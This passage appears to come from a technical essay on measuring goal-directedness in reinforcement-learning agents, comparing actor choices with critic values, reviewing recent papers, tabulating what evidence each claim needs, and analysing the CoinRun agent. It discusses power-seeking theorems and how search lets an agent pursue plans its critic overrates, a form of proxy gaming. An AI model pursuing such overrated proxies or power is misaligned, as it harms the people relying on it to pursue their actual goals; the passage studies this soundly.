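A tester could use a critic's values in this formula. Because the temperature adjusts itself, multiplying all the values by 10 would not change the score, which removes one of the scale problems of the raw greedy gap. The method can also search for the best-fitting utility function, but this brings back the problem of an invented value function, because every deterministic policy gets the top score if the search can assign any value to any action in any state.

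*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that builds a tower 22 units high, when random building would reach 10 and full use of its abilities would reach 30, scores 12/20, or 0.6. One minus the normalised greedy gap has the same form but uses the critic's values instead of results. The two measures can differ, since the CoinRun actor could score well by its critic's values on training levels and still make poor use of its running and jumping when the coin moves.

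Measuring an agent's results can't show what produces them, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests, in which the environment changes or contains several goals, with probes of the model's internal representations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol for governance that grades how firmly a system holds a goal. At the lowest level, the system only reacts. At the second, it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at the third, it keeps the goal within a single context. An agent can be quite goal-directed on this scale without precisely maximising anything.

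Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. In a maze that contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a definition based on optimal behaviour can't distinguish a cheese-seeking mouse from an aimless one. If the mouse does reach some cheese, its goal could have been that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the observer has to decide how finely to distinguish between goals. They argue that probing a network's internals doesn't avoid the problem, because the probe is trained on examples that someone has already labelled as goal-directed. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

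That warning is fair, but it applies less to the greedy gap than to a general measure of purpose. The gap compares one network's choice with another network's numbers, in stated states and by a stated rule, so nobody has to decide what the mouse wants. The objection is stronger when someone infers from "the actor takes the action this critic rates highest" that "the agent wants what the critic values".

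### How much maximisation a claim needs

Some claims about agents depend on exact maximisation. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves results about which actions are optimal for more reward functions than others. Suppose, for example, that going left leads to one final state, going right gives a choice of three, and each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Going right is optimal 75% of the time, because three of the four states are on the right. But if the agent may settle for any state within 0.1 of the best, going left is acceptable 35% of the time instead of 25%, and the results don't determine what the agent will do when both directions are acceptable. The agent may well still tend to go right, but showing this requires an argument about how its training resolves such cases.

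Other claims require only a small gap. If a critic is accurate and the gap is small in every state the agent may reach, the performance bounds limit how much return the actor can lose. But a gap of at most 0.01 is enough to predict the actor's choice only in states where every other action is worth at least 0.01 less than the best one.

Many explanations, such as the one for the single-goal agent's exploration, need just a tendency.

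| Claim | What it needs | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about optimal policies applies to this agent | Exact maximisation of the right objective | Greedy choice by construction and correct values, or a version of the theorem that allows errors |
| The agent will take this particular action | A gap smaller than the lead of the best action | Gap and lead measured in that state |
| Closing the gap would gain little return | A small gap and an accurate critic | Largest gaps on runs of both the actor and its replacement |
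| The agent tends to go where values are high | Better-than-random choices by the critic's ranking | Normalised gap, and changes in behaviour after retraining on an edited critic |
| The agent goes right when the coin moves | Nothing about the critic | Direct tests with moved coins |

People often defend a claim from one row with evidence from another. Finding that an agent tends to visit high-valued places doesn't show that it will never enter a low-valued one, and a measured gap between actor and critic doesn't refute an explanation that predicts only a tendency. In the permeable-wall test, however, the actor moved away from the critic's peak every time. The critic's values didn't predict even the general direction of movement in that situation, which counts against the weaker explanation too.

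### When the agent searches as it acts

A developer can make an agent choose the actions its critic rates highest by having it search for them at every step. The critic's ratings then explain the agent's choices much better, but errors in those ratings also affect the choices more directly.

A trained actor no longer uses its critic, so its actions aren't affected if the critic is badly wrong about a situation that never came up in training. An agent that searches evaluates every new situation with the critic, so the same error can mislead it the first time the situation arises. Searching also favours actions the critic overrates, as the best-of-N experiments showed.

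If the CoinRun agent chose its moves by looking one step ahead with the critic, then at a permeable wall with no coin, it would prefer the spot in front of the wall and stay there. It still wouldn't go back for the coin, because the coin doesn't affect the critic's values. The agent would be pursuing the critic's substitute for the coin instead of the actor's, and neither would earn the reward.

Searching over longer plans gives the agent more chances to find one that its critic overrates. With four possible moves, a one-step search compares four options, while a ten-step search can choose among 4¹⁰, or about a million, plans. If the critic badly overrates one plan in 100,000, the longer search includes about ten such plans. Considering an extra plan is harmless only if the agent can recognise when the plan is bad and reject it.

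An agent that considers only two or three plans avoids most of the exposure to its critic's mistakes, unless the plans come from a network that already tends to produce ones the critic overrates.
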